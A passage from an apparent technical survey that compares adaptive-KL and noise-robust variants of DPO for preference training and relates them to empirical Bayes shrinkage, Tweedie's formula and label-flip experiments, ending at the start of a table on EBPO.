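| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 17.2% |

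β-DPO scored 43.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model. ε-DPO had the best length-controlled score on both models, but on Arena-Hard with Mistral it was less than a point ahead of DPO. Six of the nine other training methods in the comparison did better there, and the best of them scored 22.6%.

Lee and colleagues also compared ε-DPO with TR-DPO, which loosens the KL penalty by updating the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, and the other gradually blends the two. Both versions treat all pairs alike. With the Llama model, they scored 42.8% and 43.5% on the length-controlled measure, below ε-DPO. Without the length correction, they scored 47.2% and 46.8%, above ε-DPO's 44.9%.

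The DPO, β-DPO and TR-DPO scores in these comparisons came from earlier papers. In a fairer test, Lee and colleagues themselves trained a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on Anthropic HH with DPO, TR-DPO and ε-DPO, starting each method from the same four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5. ε-DPO's best run beat DPO's best run, and TR-DPO did worse than ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. This makes it less likely that ε-DPO's advantage comes only from a badly chosen β for DPO. But β changes during an ε-DPO run, so the four ε-DPO runs covered values that the four DPO runs did not.

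### MADPO: a multiplier from a reward model

MADPO, Rho's method, trains a reward model on the preference data and uses it to estimate each pair's margin, ĝ_i. It is designed to make the policy learn a margin of c_i·ĝ_i instead of ĝ_i. The multiplier c_i is above 1 for small margins, falls to 1 at a threshold τ (not the prior standard deviation here), and is below 1 for larger margins. Multiplying a target by 4 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 4, so MADPO gives a low effective β to pairs with small margins.

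It does this by keeping β fixed and multiplying each pair's loss by a weight:

w_i = logistic(c_i·ĝ_i) / logistic(ĝ_i)

If c = 4 and a pair of responses has an estimated margin of 1, the weight is 0.98/0.73, or 1.34, when the label agrees with the reward model. When the label disagrees, ĝ is −1 and the weight is 0.018/0.27, or 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of labels for such pairs would agree with the reward model. After weighting, training proceeds as if 98% did.

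MADPO amplifies small margins mostly by ignoring labels that contradict the reward model. Amplifying them is the opposite of shrinkage, because it treats estimated margins near zero as larger than they are. A benefit from MADPO could therefore come from removing wrong labels.

The reduction for large margins is much weaker than the multiplier suggests. Beyond the threshold, a label that agrees with the reward model keeps a weight of at least one half, and a label that disagrees keeps a weight of 1, so the target falls by at most log 2, or 0.69. A pair with a margin of 8 would still have a target of at least 7.3, however small c_i was.

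Rho tested MADPO on summarizing Reddit posts, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs. A Gemini model then compared summaries of 1,000 new posts at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. It judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and Rho counted a win only when the verdicts agreed. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. With 1,000 posts, the standard error is up to about 3 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance, but the largest probably isn't.

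An ablation compared partial versions of MADPO with the model before preference training:

| Training method | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45 |
| Only reducing large margins | 48 to 52 |
| Only amplifying small margins | 80 to 83 |

Amplifying small margins therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. In a direct comparison, full MADPO roughly tied with the amplification-only version at four temperatures and led by 5.2 points at the fifth, where the model always chose its most likely next token. This fits the calculation above, where the reduction for large margins barely changes the target.

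The ablation does not show that the multiplier needs to differ between pairs. In Rho's sensitivity tests, the threshold was typically 7, and a true margin that large would mean that 99.9% of labels agree. Most pairs probably fall below it, in which case MADPO lowers the effective β for almost the whole dataset. With β fixed at 0.1, raising the maximum multiplier from 2 to 6 increased the lead over the starting model from 39 to 59 points. Rho tuned β for DPO over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A multiplier of 4 with β = 0.01 would correspond to a uniform β of 0.0025, which is below that range.

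Rho also ran a stress test that inverted the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large estimated margins. With gradient clipping turned off, MADPO's gradients stayed about as large as DPO's. Removing MADPO's cap on weights made them orders of magnitude larger.

The cap gives a weight of 1 to any label that the reward model contradicts by τ or more, so MADPO treats these pairs just as DPO does. The test confirms that the cap prevents unstable training, but it measured only gradient size, not summary quality. Oddly, the cap can also give more weight to a label that the reward model contradicts strongly than to one it contradicts slightly. With τ = 7 and c = 4 at small margins, a label contradicted by 1 has a weight of 0.07, while one contradicted by 8 has a weight of 1.

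### Rules based on uncertainty, probability or reward

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, proposes DualLoop-DPO, which raises β on batches where the policy is uncertain. If H is a batch's entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, then

β = β_base · (1 + 4H)

A slower control raises β_base when the policy is further from the reference model than a target distance and lowers it when the policy is closer.

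The DualLoop-DPO experiment used only about 300 training pairs, 120 steps and one random seed. Two AI judges compared DualLoop-DPO with β-DPO and ε-DPO. One preferred DualLoop-DPO about 91% of the time against either method, and the other about 64%. On Anthropic HH, where the judges chose the safer response, DualLoop-DPO beat the model it started from in only 30.5% of comparisons.

The best fixed β in Chai's search was 0.2, the highest value tried. DualLoop-DPO can easily exceed this, since an entropy of 0.5 turns a β_base of 0.1 into 0.3. A larger fixed β might therefore have done as well. The win rates are also hard to reconcile. The best fixed β won about 88% of comparisons with the starting model, and DualLoop-DPO won 86% against the fixed β. Under a Bradley–Terry model, DualLoop-DPO should then have beaten the starting model about 98% of the time, but it did so 87% of the time. The 88%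 figure comes from only 50 prompts, but the gap suggests that these win rates do not measure quality on a single scale.

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses two coefficients for each pair, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response. The researchers are concerned that, as DPO training proceeds, the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred response's. If the policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is five times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred response's.

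AdaDPO compensates by multiplying the preferred response's coefficient by e^d. In practice it uses the average change per token instead of the total, and caps the multiplier at 2. For two responses of 200 tokens each, d = 100 gives a multiplier of e^0.5, or about 1.65. AdaDPO is better understood as a way of balancing gradients than as a way of varying KL strength, because a KL strength, in the sense used so far, must be the same for both responses to a prompt.

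*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to online training, where the policy learns from responses it has just generated. Its method, ADRPO, sets the penalty coefficient for each response to β0 − A, where the advantage A measures how much better the response scores than others to the same prompt. The penalty is therefore weaker for better responses.

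For language models, Fan and colleagues set β0 to 0.04 and limited A to between −0.04 and 0.04. They built ADRPO on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that usually rescales advantages to have a standard deviation of 1. If ADRPO keeps this rescaling, most advantages would hit one of the limits, so the coefficient would usually be 0 for good responses and 0.08 for poor ones. If a response scores well because the reward model overrates it, ADRPO removes the penalty, whereas the shrinkage rule would strengthen it.

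Fan and colleagues tested ADRPO on two language models with about half a billion parameters each, an image generator, and a model that answers questions about audio. ADRPO scored 76.0% on the audio benchmark, compared with 74.2% for GRPO. On one of the small language models, its final reward was five times GRPO's. GRPO used a fixed β of 0.04 in both comparisons, so a different fixed value might have narrowed the gaps.

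### Opposite rules, similar gains

β-DPO raises β when margins are large. ε-DPO tends to do the reverse, and Lee and colleagues argue that β-DPO has the direction wrong. In DPO a larger β also increases the gradient, as explained earlier, so they see a higher β on small-margin pairs as a way to learn more from pairs that confuse the policy. They suspect that the per-pair version of β-DPO failed because it gives those pairs too little weight.

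They also question whether the policy's margin measures the quality of a pair at all. In one example, a user asks about the background of the singer Bessie Smith. The preferred response is only a list of links, while the rejected one at least attempts a biography. The policy's margin was very large and positive, so β-DPO's formula would assign the pair a high β, even though the label looks wrong. In another example, the rejected response recommends a baguette recipe but doesn't include one. The label seems right here, but the margin was strongly negative. These examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate the ambiguity of the policy's margin described earlier.

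In γ-PO, a method with dynamic target margins, Sun and colleagues vary the offset in the DPO loss instead of β. The offset raises the target for d_i. Pairs that already have large margins get larger offsets, and a penalty keeps the offsets from becoming too unequal. Sun and colleagues reason that a large margin indicates a trustworthy label, whereas Wu and colleagues, in the β-DPO paper, see it as a reason for caution. Junkang Wu is an author of both papers.

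The table compares how the rules treat large-margin pairs relative to small-margin ones. The third column shows how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit a large-margin pair, and the fourth shows how strongly that pair pushes the policy for a given d.

| Method | Change on large-margin pairs | Distance needed to fit the pair | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Larger β | Smaller | Stronger early in training |
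| ε-DPO | Smaller β | Larger | Weaker early in training |
| MADPO | Smaller multiplier | Smaller | Weaker |
| γ-PO | Larger offset | Larger | Stronger |

The four methods cover every combination of distance and push, and all four have beaten DPO in published tests. If the main benefit came from holding large-margin pairs closer to the reference model, ε-DPO and γ-PO should have done worse than a fixed β. If it came from giving these pairs less weight, β-DPO and γ-PO should have done worse.

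Each rule may suit the data its developers used, since the datasets differ and the methods measure margins differently. A simpler explanation is that the direction of the adjustment matters less than the other changes that came with it, such as the filter in β-DPO or the gradual drift of the shared β in ε-DPO.

The experiments also can't separate shrinkage from gradient weighting. β-DPO, ε-DPO and DualLoop-DPO use the varied β directly in the DPO loss, which changes both how far the policy moves from the reference model and how much weight each pair's gradient gets. None of them rescales the loss to hold the gradient weight constant, so a gain could come from either effect.

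### How much is tuning?

Each new rule also adds settings to tune. For each base model, Lee and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three values of ε, but they used a published score for DPO. Wu and colleagues tried nine values of α and five filtering ratios. Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score well, especially when the scores are noisy.

Chen and colleagues show how much tuning can improve DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four learning rates and four values of β, for 16 runs each of DPO and AdaDPO. The best DPO run had a length-controlled score of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, the same score that Lee and colleagues reported for ε-DPO on the same base model. Their evaluations may differ somewhat, because the untrained model scored 28.5% in one paper and 26.0% in the other. Even if this difference accounts for 2.5 points, more than half of ε-DPO's 6.1-point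 lead over DPO could be due to tuning.

With equal tuning, AdaDPO's best run scored 48.3%, 1.9 points higher than DPO's best run, and each score had a standard error of 1.8 points. AdaDPO also scored higher in 13 of the 16 settings, which is better evidence of a real effect than comparing the best runs. On Arena-Hard, DPO's best run scored slightly higher, at 42.9% to AdaDPO's 41.5%.

Sun and colleagues also tuned every method they compared, on four base models. They included rDPO, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong and softens them all by the same amount. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate.

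| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.8 / 32.7 | 22.5 / 17.1 | 67.8 / 60.3 | 32.3 / 54.3 |
| rDPO | 47.8 / 34.4 | 23.7 / 17.5 | 68.2 / 59.1 | 34.1 / 65.2 |
| β-DPO | 48.2 / 36.4 | 23.3 / 17.5 | 68.0 / 61.0 | 32.4 / 61.0 |
| γ-PO with DPO | 47.8 / 35.1 | 23.8 / 17.5 | 70.6 / 64.1 | 34.4 / 68.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO scores 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than DPO, with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.5. Its gains on Arena-Hard are larger for Llama and Qwen. But rDPO, which makes the same correction to every pair, does about as well as β-DPO overall. Of the adaptive methods here, only γ-PO is clearly ahead of rDPO, and only on Gemma.

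In a further test on Mistral, Sun and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random and trained with versions of SimPO. They averaged three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard. γ-PO's lead over plain SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. The lead did not grow with the noise, although one might expect it to if γ-PO worked by protecting the policy from bad labels. However, adaptive shrinkage should help when some pairs are noisier than others, and the random flips were equally likely for every pair.

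## Small margins, large margins and outliers

β-DPO and ε-DPO treat large margins in opposite ways, and neither estimates how noisy a label is. Setting the shrinkage by the size of the margin can still be sound. In Jiang and Zhang's experiments every measurement was equally noisy, yet adapting to each measurement's value cut the error enormously. Whether a rule should enlarge small margins or shrink them depends on the distribution of the true margins, so each published rule implies an assumption about that distribution, and a trainer can test the assumption on data.

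### Tweedie's formula

Suppose every estimate ĝ is the true margin g plus normal noise with the same known variance σ². Suppose also that the order of the two responses is random, so positive and negative margins are equally common. Let m(ĝ) be the density of the estimates, meaning how common each value is across the dataset. The posterior mean then has the form given earlier:

E[g | ĝ] = ĝ + σ² · (d/dĝ) log m(ĝ)

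The formula follows from writing m(ĝ) as an average, over the prior, of normal curves centred on the possible values of g. Differentiating the curve centred on g multiplies it by (g − ĝ)/σ². Dividing by m(ĝ) turns the average over the prior into an average over the posterior, so the slope of log m equals (E[g | ĝ] − ĝ)/σ², which rearranges to the formula.

Statisticians call it Tweedie's formula. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the first report of it to Herbert Robbins in 1956, but *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) cites later work that found it in a 1926 paper by Dyson.

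The formula moves each estimate towards values that are more common. If estimates slightly above 1 are rarer than estimates slightly below 1, an estimate of 1 should shrink. It should grow only if the density of estimates is rising at 1.

The derivative of the posterior mean with respect to ĝ is the posterior variance of g divided by σ². This is never negative, so under these assumptions a larger estimate never has a smaller posterior mean.

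### Three distributions of true margins

With a normal prior, log m has a slope of −ĝ/(τ² + σ²), so the formula recovers the constant factor τ²/(τ² + σ²). Efron and Morris describe this prior as a belief that the true values are "of comparable magnitude". Sinha and Hart quote them and add that this belief is not always realistic.

In a second dataset, most pairs might be ties and a few might have large margins. A small estimate then probably comes from a tie, so nearly all of it is noise. A large estimate almost certainly comes from a pair with a large margin and needs little shrinkage.

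In a third, every true margin might be either a or −a, so that one response is always better by the same amount. The density of the estimates is then proportional to exp(−ĝ²/2σ²) · cosh(aĝ/σ²), and Tweedie's formula gives

E[g | ĝ] = a · tanh(aĝ/σ²)

Near zero, this multiplies the estimate by a²/σ², so it enlarges small margins when a > σ. Its output never exceeds a, however large the estimate is.

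The table gives posterior means with σ² = 1. In the middle case, 90% of true margins are exactly zero and the rest are normally distributed with a variance of 40.

| Estimated margin | Normal prior (τ² = 4) | Mostly zero, a few large | Always +2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 2.0 |

All three priors have a variance of 4, so a trainer who tuned a single factor would choose 0.8 for each dataset and get a mean squared error of 0.80. Under the normal prior, the posterior mean does no better, but it cuts the error to 0.19 in the mostly-zero case and 0.27 in the two-point case. Using the wrong column would cause large errors, because at an estimate of 1 the second and third columns differ by a factor of about 70.

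### What the published rules assume

IPO is the limiting case of the two-point prior. It gives every pair a target of the same size and takes the sign from the label. This target would be the posterior mean if all true margins had the same size and every label were correct.

The per-pair version of β-DPO is close to the two-point rule as well. Treat the policy's margin M as if it were an estimate of the true margin. Using β_i in place of β0 then amounts to replacing M with

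M · β0/β_i = M / [1 + α(M − M0)]

With α = 0.6 and M0 = 1, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.71, a margin of 1 stays the same, and a margin of 3 becomes 1.36. The result cannot exceed 1/α, or 1.67. Like the tanh curve, the transformation raises small positive margins and caps large ones.

MADPO also enlarges small margins and reduces large ones, but it can give a pair with a smaller estimated margin a larger target, which no prior could justify if the noise is normal with constant variance. For example, suppose the threshold is 7, the maximum multiplier is 4, the minimum is 0.5 and the transition rate is 1. In Rho's formula the multiplier is exactly 1 at the threshold, so a margin of 7 has a target of 7, while a margin of 4 has a target of 12.8.

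ε-DPO and γ-PO adjust in the other direction. They favour pairs with large margins over pairs with small ones, as the mostly-zero prior requires. That prior only ever shrinks, however, whereas both methods can raise the target on large-margin pairs above the one that plain DPO would use.

The four methods might therefore all suit the data their developers tested them on, if some of those datasets consist mostly of ties and others mostly of clear preferences, but confirming this would require evidence about the margins.

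### Evidence about real margins

Under the two-point belief, the observed margins follow an equal mixture of two normal curves centred on a and −a. This mixture has a dip at zero exactly when a is larger than σ, which is also the condition for enlarging small margins. A trainer can check for the dip by scoring the pairs with a reward model, shuffling the order of the responses in each pair and plotting the score differences. If the plot has a single peak at zero, enlarging small margins is wrong, provided the noise is roughly normal.

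Wu and colleagues plotted the margins of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic HH, and the distribution has long tails on both sides. These tails count against the two-point belief, because if it were right and the noise were normal, estimates far beyond *a* would be extremely rare. But the errors in the policy's own margins may not be normal, so the tails might come from the noise instead.

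How developers build a dataset also affects which prior fits. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) argues that small effects are common and large ones rare in many fields, so the distribution of all effects should have a single peak at zero. It adds that the distribution of detectable effects will probably have two peaks, one on each side of zero. Developers who discard near-ties before training create the same gap around zero, which makes the two-point prior more accurate for the remaining pairs.

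Repeated annotation can test whether margins vary in size without using a reward model. Suppose two annotators agree 73% of the time. If every pair has a margin of the same size, each preference rate must be 84% or 16%, and four annotators should split evenly on 11% of pairs. Under the Beta prior used earlier, which has the same agreement rate but allows margins of all sizes, they should split evenly on 15%. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and enough pairs to distinguish these two priors, since the standard error of the share of even splits would be below 0.4 percentage points.

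Some evidence suggests that margins differ in size. Chittepu and colleagues trained with labels marking which of two preferences was stronger, then repeated the training after flipping each label with probability one half, which removed all information from the labels. Win rates fell for both versions of the method. If all margins were the same size, the labels would have had no information to lose. The original labels came from scores given by language models, so the test shows that margins differ according to AI judges, but not necessarily according to people.

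### Estimating the density instead

A trainer could also estimate m from the data and apply Tweedie's formula directly, without choosing a prior. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows how errors in this estimate affect the posterior mean. If the estimated slope of log m is off by some amount, the posterior mean is off by σ² times that amount, so the added squared error is proportional to σ⁴. For a pair with four times the noise variance, the same error in the slope adds sixteen times as much squared error.

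Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, raise the further objection that a smooth curve fitted to the estimates may not be a density that any prior could produce. In that case, the "posterior mean" calculated from it is not a true posterior mean. They expect this problem in the tails and where most true values are near zero. By the earlier result about slopes, if the fitted rule ever gives a larger estimate a smaller posterior mean, no prior matches the curve.

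Jiang and Zhang's method avoids this problem by estimating a prior and deriving the density from it, but it is weak at the extremes. Polson and colleagues point out that the estimated prior consists of a small number of separate points, all within the range of the data. It therefore cannot represent true values larger than any yet observed, and the right amount of shrinkage is hardest to judge for the most extreme pairs.

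### A large margin or a large error

An estimate far from the rest could come from a pair with an unusually large true margin, or from an unusually large error. In the 1970s, Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan worked out when a Bayesian analysis favours each explanation. It depends on whether the prior or the noise has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are less rare under it. The posterior mean stays close to the extreme estimate if the prior has the heavier tail, but returns towards the prior centre if the noise does, in which case the most extreme estimates barely affect it.

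The two cases below show how far apart the two answers can be. In both, 95% of pairs have normally distributed margins with a variance of 4 and normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The other 5% have a margin variance of 100 in one case and a noise variance of 97 in the other.

| Estimated margin | Posterior mean with occasional large margins | Posterior mean with occasional large errors |
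|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

The two rules barely differ up to an estimate of 4, but at 10 one keeps 99% of the estimate and the other 4%.

With these numbers, the estimates have exactly the same distribution in both cases, where 95% of them have a variance of 5 and 5% have a variance of 101. Data with one estimate per pair therefore cannot show which column applies, no matter how much of it there is. Tweedie's formula cannot distinguish the cases either, because it assumes normal noise and so always gives the first column.

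A second, independent estimate for the extreme pairs would usually distinguish large margins from errors. A pair with a first estimate of 10 should score close to 10 again if its margin is large, and much closer to zero if the first estimate was an error. Only a few pairs are this extreme, so this would require little extra annotation.

In the second column, the posterior mean also falls as the estimate rises from 6 to 10, which cannot happen with normal noise. Heavy-tailed noise could therefore justify a falling target like MADPO's. Rho instead argues for reducing large margins on the grounds that these pairs are easy and the policy can become overconfident on them.

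### Rules that protect large values

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy for cases like Roberto Clemente's, where shrinkage moved the estimate too far from an exceptional batting average. Their limited-translation rule applies the usual shrinkage but never moves an estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors. For Clemente, a limit of one standard error (about .066) would have given an estimate of .334 instead of .290, closer to the .346 he went on to hit.

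This protection raises the average error only slightly. With a normal prior and τ² = σ² = 1, full shrinkage has a mean squared error of 0.50. Limiting the move to one standard error raises it to 0.53, which keeps 94% of the improvement over the raw estimates. For a pair with a true margin of 4, full shrinkage has an expected squared error of 4.25. With the limit, the expected squared error can't exceed 2 for any true margin.

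The horseshoe prior has a similar effect without a fixed limit. Each true value has a normal prior with its own variance λ²τ², where λ follows a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a very heavy tail. When τ equals σ, the prior distribution of the shrinkage factor is shaped like a horseshoe, highest near 0 and near 1. Before an estimate is observed, it is therefore probably either almost all noise or almost all signal under this prior.

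The table gives the fraction of each estimate that three rules keep, with τ² = σ² = 1.

| Estimate | Normal prior | Limited translation (one standard error) | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Smaller values of τ shrink small estimates more but still leave very large ones almost unchanged. Polson and colleagues prefer the horseshoe to Jiang and Zhang's method when most true values are near zero, and would put a prior on τ rather than use a single estimate of it.

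Stephens's adaptive shrinkage method fits the shape of the prior to the data and uses each estimate's own standard error. The prior is a mixture of a point mass at zero and many normal distributions centred on zero, with variances fixed in advance on a grid from very small to very large. The method finds the mixture weights that best explain the estimates, with a small penalty that favours exact zeros. It then calculates a posterior for each true value. This takes about 20 seconds for 100,000 estimates on a laptop, so computing time would not be an obstacle for a preference dataset.

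In one simulation, Stephens gave half the measurements a standard error of 1 and the other half a standard error of 10. Including the noisy half made the results for the precise half less certain under standard methods for detecting real effects, but did not change them under adaptive shrinkage.

Because every part of the prior has its peak at zero, this method can never enlarge an estimate. It would be the wrong choice for a dataset in which nearly all margins were large. When Stephens tested it on sets of 1,000 measurements whose true values had two separate peaks, its estimate of the prior was still generally closer to the truth than the unrestricted nonparametric estimate. But Sinha and Hart warn that assuming a single peak can give very poor estimates when the peaks are far apart, and they shrink each measurement towards the nearest cluster instead.

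Limited translation, the horseshoe and the basic version of adaptive shrinkage all treat an extreme estimate as probably real. When it is more likely to come from error, they protect pairs from shrinkage that they need. Stephens's software has an option for noise with heavier tails, but the trainer still has to decide how heavy to make them.

### When a label contradicts the model

In DPO, the most troublesome outliers are pairs on which the policy confidently ranks the two responses against the label. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, but 10% of labels are then flipped by accident. If the policy's margin is right, the probability that a pair's label was flipped is 86% when β·d is −4 and 23% when it is −1.

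The calculation relies on the policy's margin, which training is supposed to change. For example, most pairs in a dataset might reward an agreeable tone, while a few hundred reward correcting a user's mistake. A policy that has learned the common pattern will also rank the agreeable response higher in those few hundred pairs, so their labels will look like errors, even though they mark the corrections that the developers most want the policy to learn.

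Losses differ in how hard they push on such a pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from a known flip rate ε. Their loss, rDPO, subtracts the average contribution of flipped labels:

[(1 − ε) · loss for the label − ε · loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. But they show that its push on each pair is DPO's plus a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), so it pushes harder than DPO on flipped labels too. It relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. By their analysis, it needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

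Two other methods reduce the push on contradicted labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, use a weight that falls once the policy disagrees strongly with the label, and periodically drop the pairs with the largest losses. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose Hölder-DPO, which also multiplies the push by the probability that the policy assigns to the label, raised to a power γ. A label's influence therefore falls to zero as the policy's disagreement with it grows, which statisticians call the redescending property. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and rDPO lack this property.

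The table compares how hard each loss pushes on a contradicted pair, relative to its push when β·d = 0. The fifth row uses the ordinary likelihood of a label that has a 10% chance of being flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues write down this likelihood but set it aside because, unlike rDPO, it does not average to the clean DPO loss over random label flips.

| Loss | β·d = −2 | β·d = −4 | β·d = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
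| IPO | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| DPO | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| ROPO (α = 6) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood with 10% flips | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | 0.2 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |

These differences match the earlier ones between light and heavy tails. IPO's squared error suits normal noise, so an extreme label has a very strong pull. DPO's push levels off, much as limited translation stops at a fixed distance. The methods in the last two rows treat noise as heavy-tailed and ignore the most extreme labels. The fifth row shows that this doesn't require a new kind of loss, because a likelihood that allows for accidental label flips is enough.

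Raising β is a poor way to reduce the influence of suspect labels in DPO, because of the step-size effect described earlier. On a pair with d = −40, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the gradient about five times as large. Lowering the pair's weight or softening its label avoids this.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the training labels at random. A separate sentiment model scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.88 and IPO scored 0.82. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On Anthropic HH without added flips, rDPO with ε set to 0.1 improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

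The film-review result shows that using the same correction for every pair can be enough when all labels are equally likely to be flipped and the network can combine evidence from thousands of pairs that reflect the same preference.

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Loss | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
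|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Dr. DPO, an earlier variant, gives less weight to pairs with high losses. Here rDPO did slightly worse than DPO, unlike in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, possibly because open-ended dialogue has fewer near-identical pairs to average over, which would make rDPO's need for more data matter more. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of labels and report that ROPO's win rates fell by at most 4%.

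Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels. Its estimate for Anthropic HH is about 25%, in line with earlier findings. After Fujisawa and colleagues removed the suspect pairs, all the methods they tested improved, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The 25% figure is rough because it depends on γ. In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, the method estimated 24% with the default γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8.

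The proof for Hölder-DPO assumes that a model that has learned the true preferences gives flipped labels a very low probability. This assumption fails for close pairs. At a true margin of 0.4, a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 40%, so its loss is not much larger than the right label's. Liang and colleagues calculate that with 30% of labels flipped and true preference rates of 60%, the policy's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before DPO's loss can reliably separate clean labels from flipped ones. In the film-review tests, both teams removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, which made flipped labels easier to recognize.

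In all of these tests with added noise, the labels were flipped at random, so a label that strongly contradicted a well-trained policy was usually wrong. None of the tests included a group of unusual but correct labels, so they don't show whether the robust losses would discard one. The pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from Anthropic HH give some reason for concern. Fujisawa and colleagues read examples and found many prompts that a model should refuse, with two responses that both gave the harmful information. Random errors would not concentrate on one kind of prompt. Removing these pairs may be sensible, since neither response is good, but it also removes training data on the prompts where developers most need the policy to change.

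## Empirical Bayes methods already used in post-training

Several recent post-training methods use empirical Bayes, estimating a prior from the data and shrinking estimates towards it. Most shrink the estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt, which reinforcement learning uses as a baseline. One shrinks the calibration of individual annotators' ratings, but none shrinks the KL strength.

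### EBPO: a shrunken baseline for each prompt

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0). GRPO, the standard algorithm, generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

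The group average is a noisy estimate of the policy's true solve rate on the prompt. With eight responses and a true rate of 50%, the average has a standard error of 18 percentage points. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal.

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, a paper from Meta, pull each group average towards a global average:

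baseline = (1 − S) · group average + S · global average, with S = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

Here n is the number of responses per prompt, σ² is the variance of a single reward around the prompt's solve rate, and τ² is the variance of solve rates between prompts. S is the share of the distance that the method removes, which equals one minus the shrinkage factor. EBPO uses Welford's algorithm to maintain running estimates of the global average and both variances. The algorithm updates a mean and a variance after each observation without storing earlier ones. The KL coefficient is fixed at 0.001.

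EBPO estimates τ² with the raw variance of the group averages, which includes sampling noise as well as true differences between prompts. Han and colleagues leave the noise in because subtracting it could produce a negative variance, and they note that this makes S smaller, so the method shrinks less. But their algorithm also estimates σ² from the pooled rewards of all prompts, which counts differences between prompts as noise and makes S larger.

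The second effect can outweigh the first. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) fits a Beta distribution with parameters 0.32 and 0.30 to the solve rates of Qwen3-4B. The distribution is U-shaped, so most prompts are either very easy or very hard for the model. Its τ² is 0.153 and its average σ² is 0.096, so the best S with eight responses is 0.07. EBPO's estimates would set S to 0.16, making the baseline's squared error about 3% higher than with no shrinkage. With less extreme solve rates, EBPO would keep part of the benefit of shrinkage.

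### Results by group size

When S is correct, shrinking reduces the baseline's squared error by the fraction S. Doubling the number of responses halves the noise in the group average, which roughly halves S. The benefit should therefore decrease as groups grow. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the largest possible reduction in baseline error if solve rates followed the Beta distribution above.

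| Responses per prompt | GRPO | EBPO | Difference | Largest possible reduction in baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
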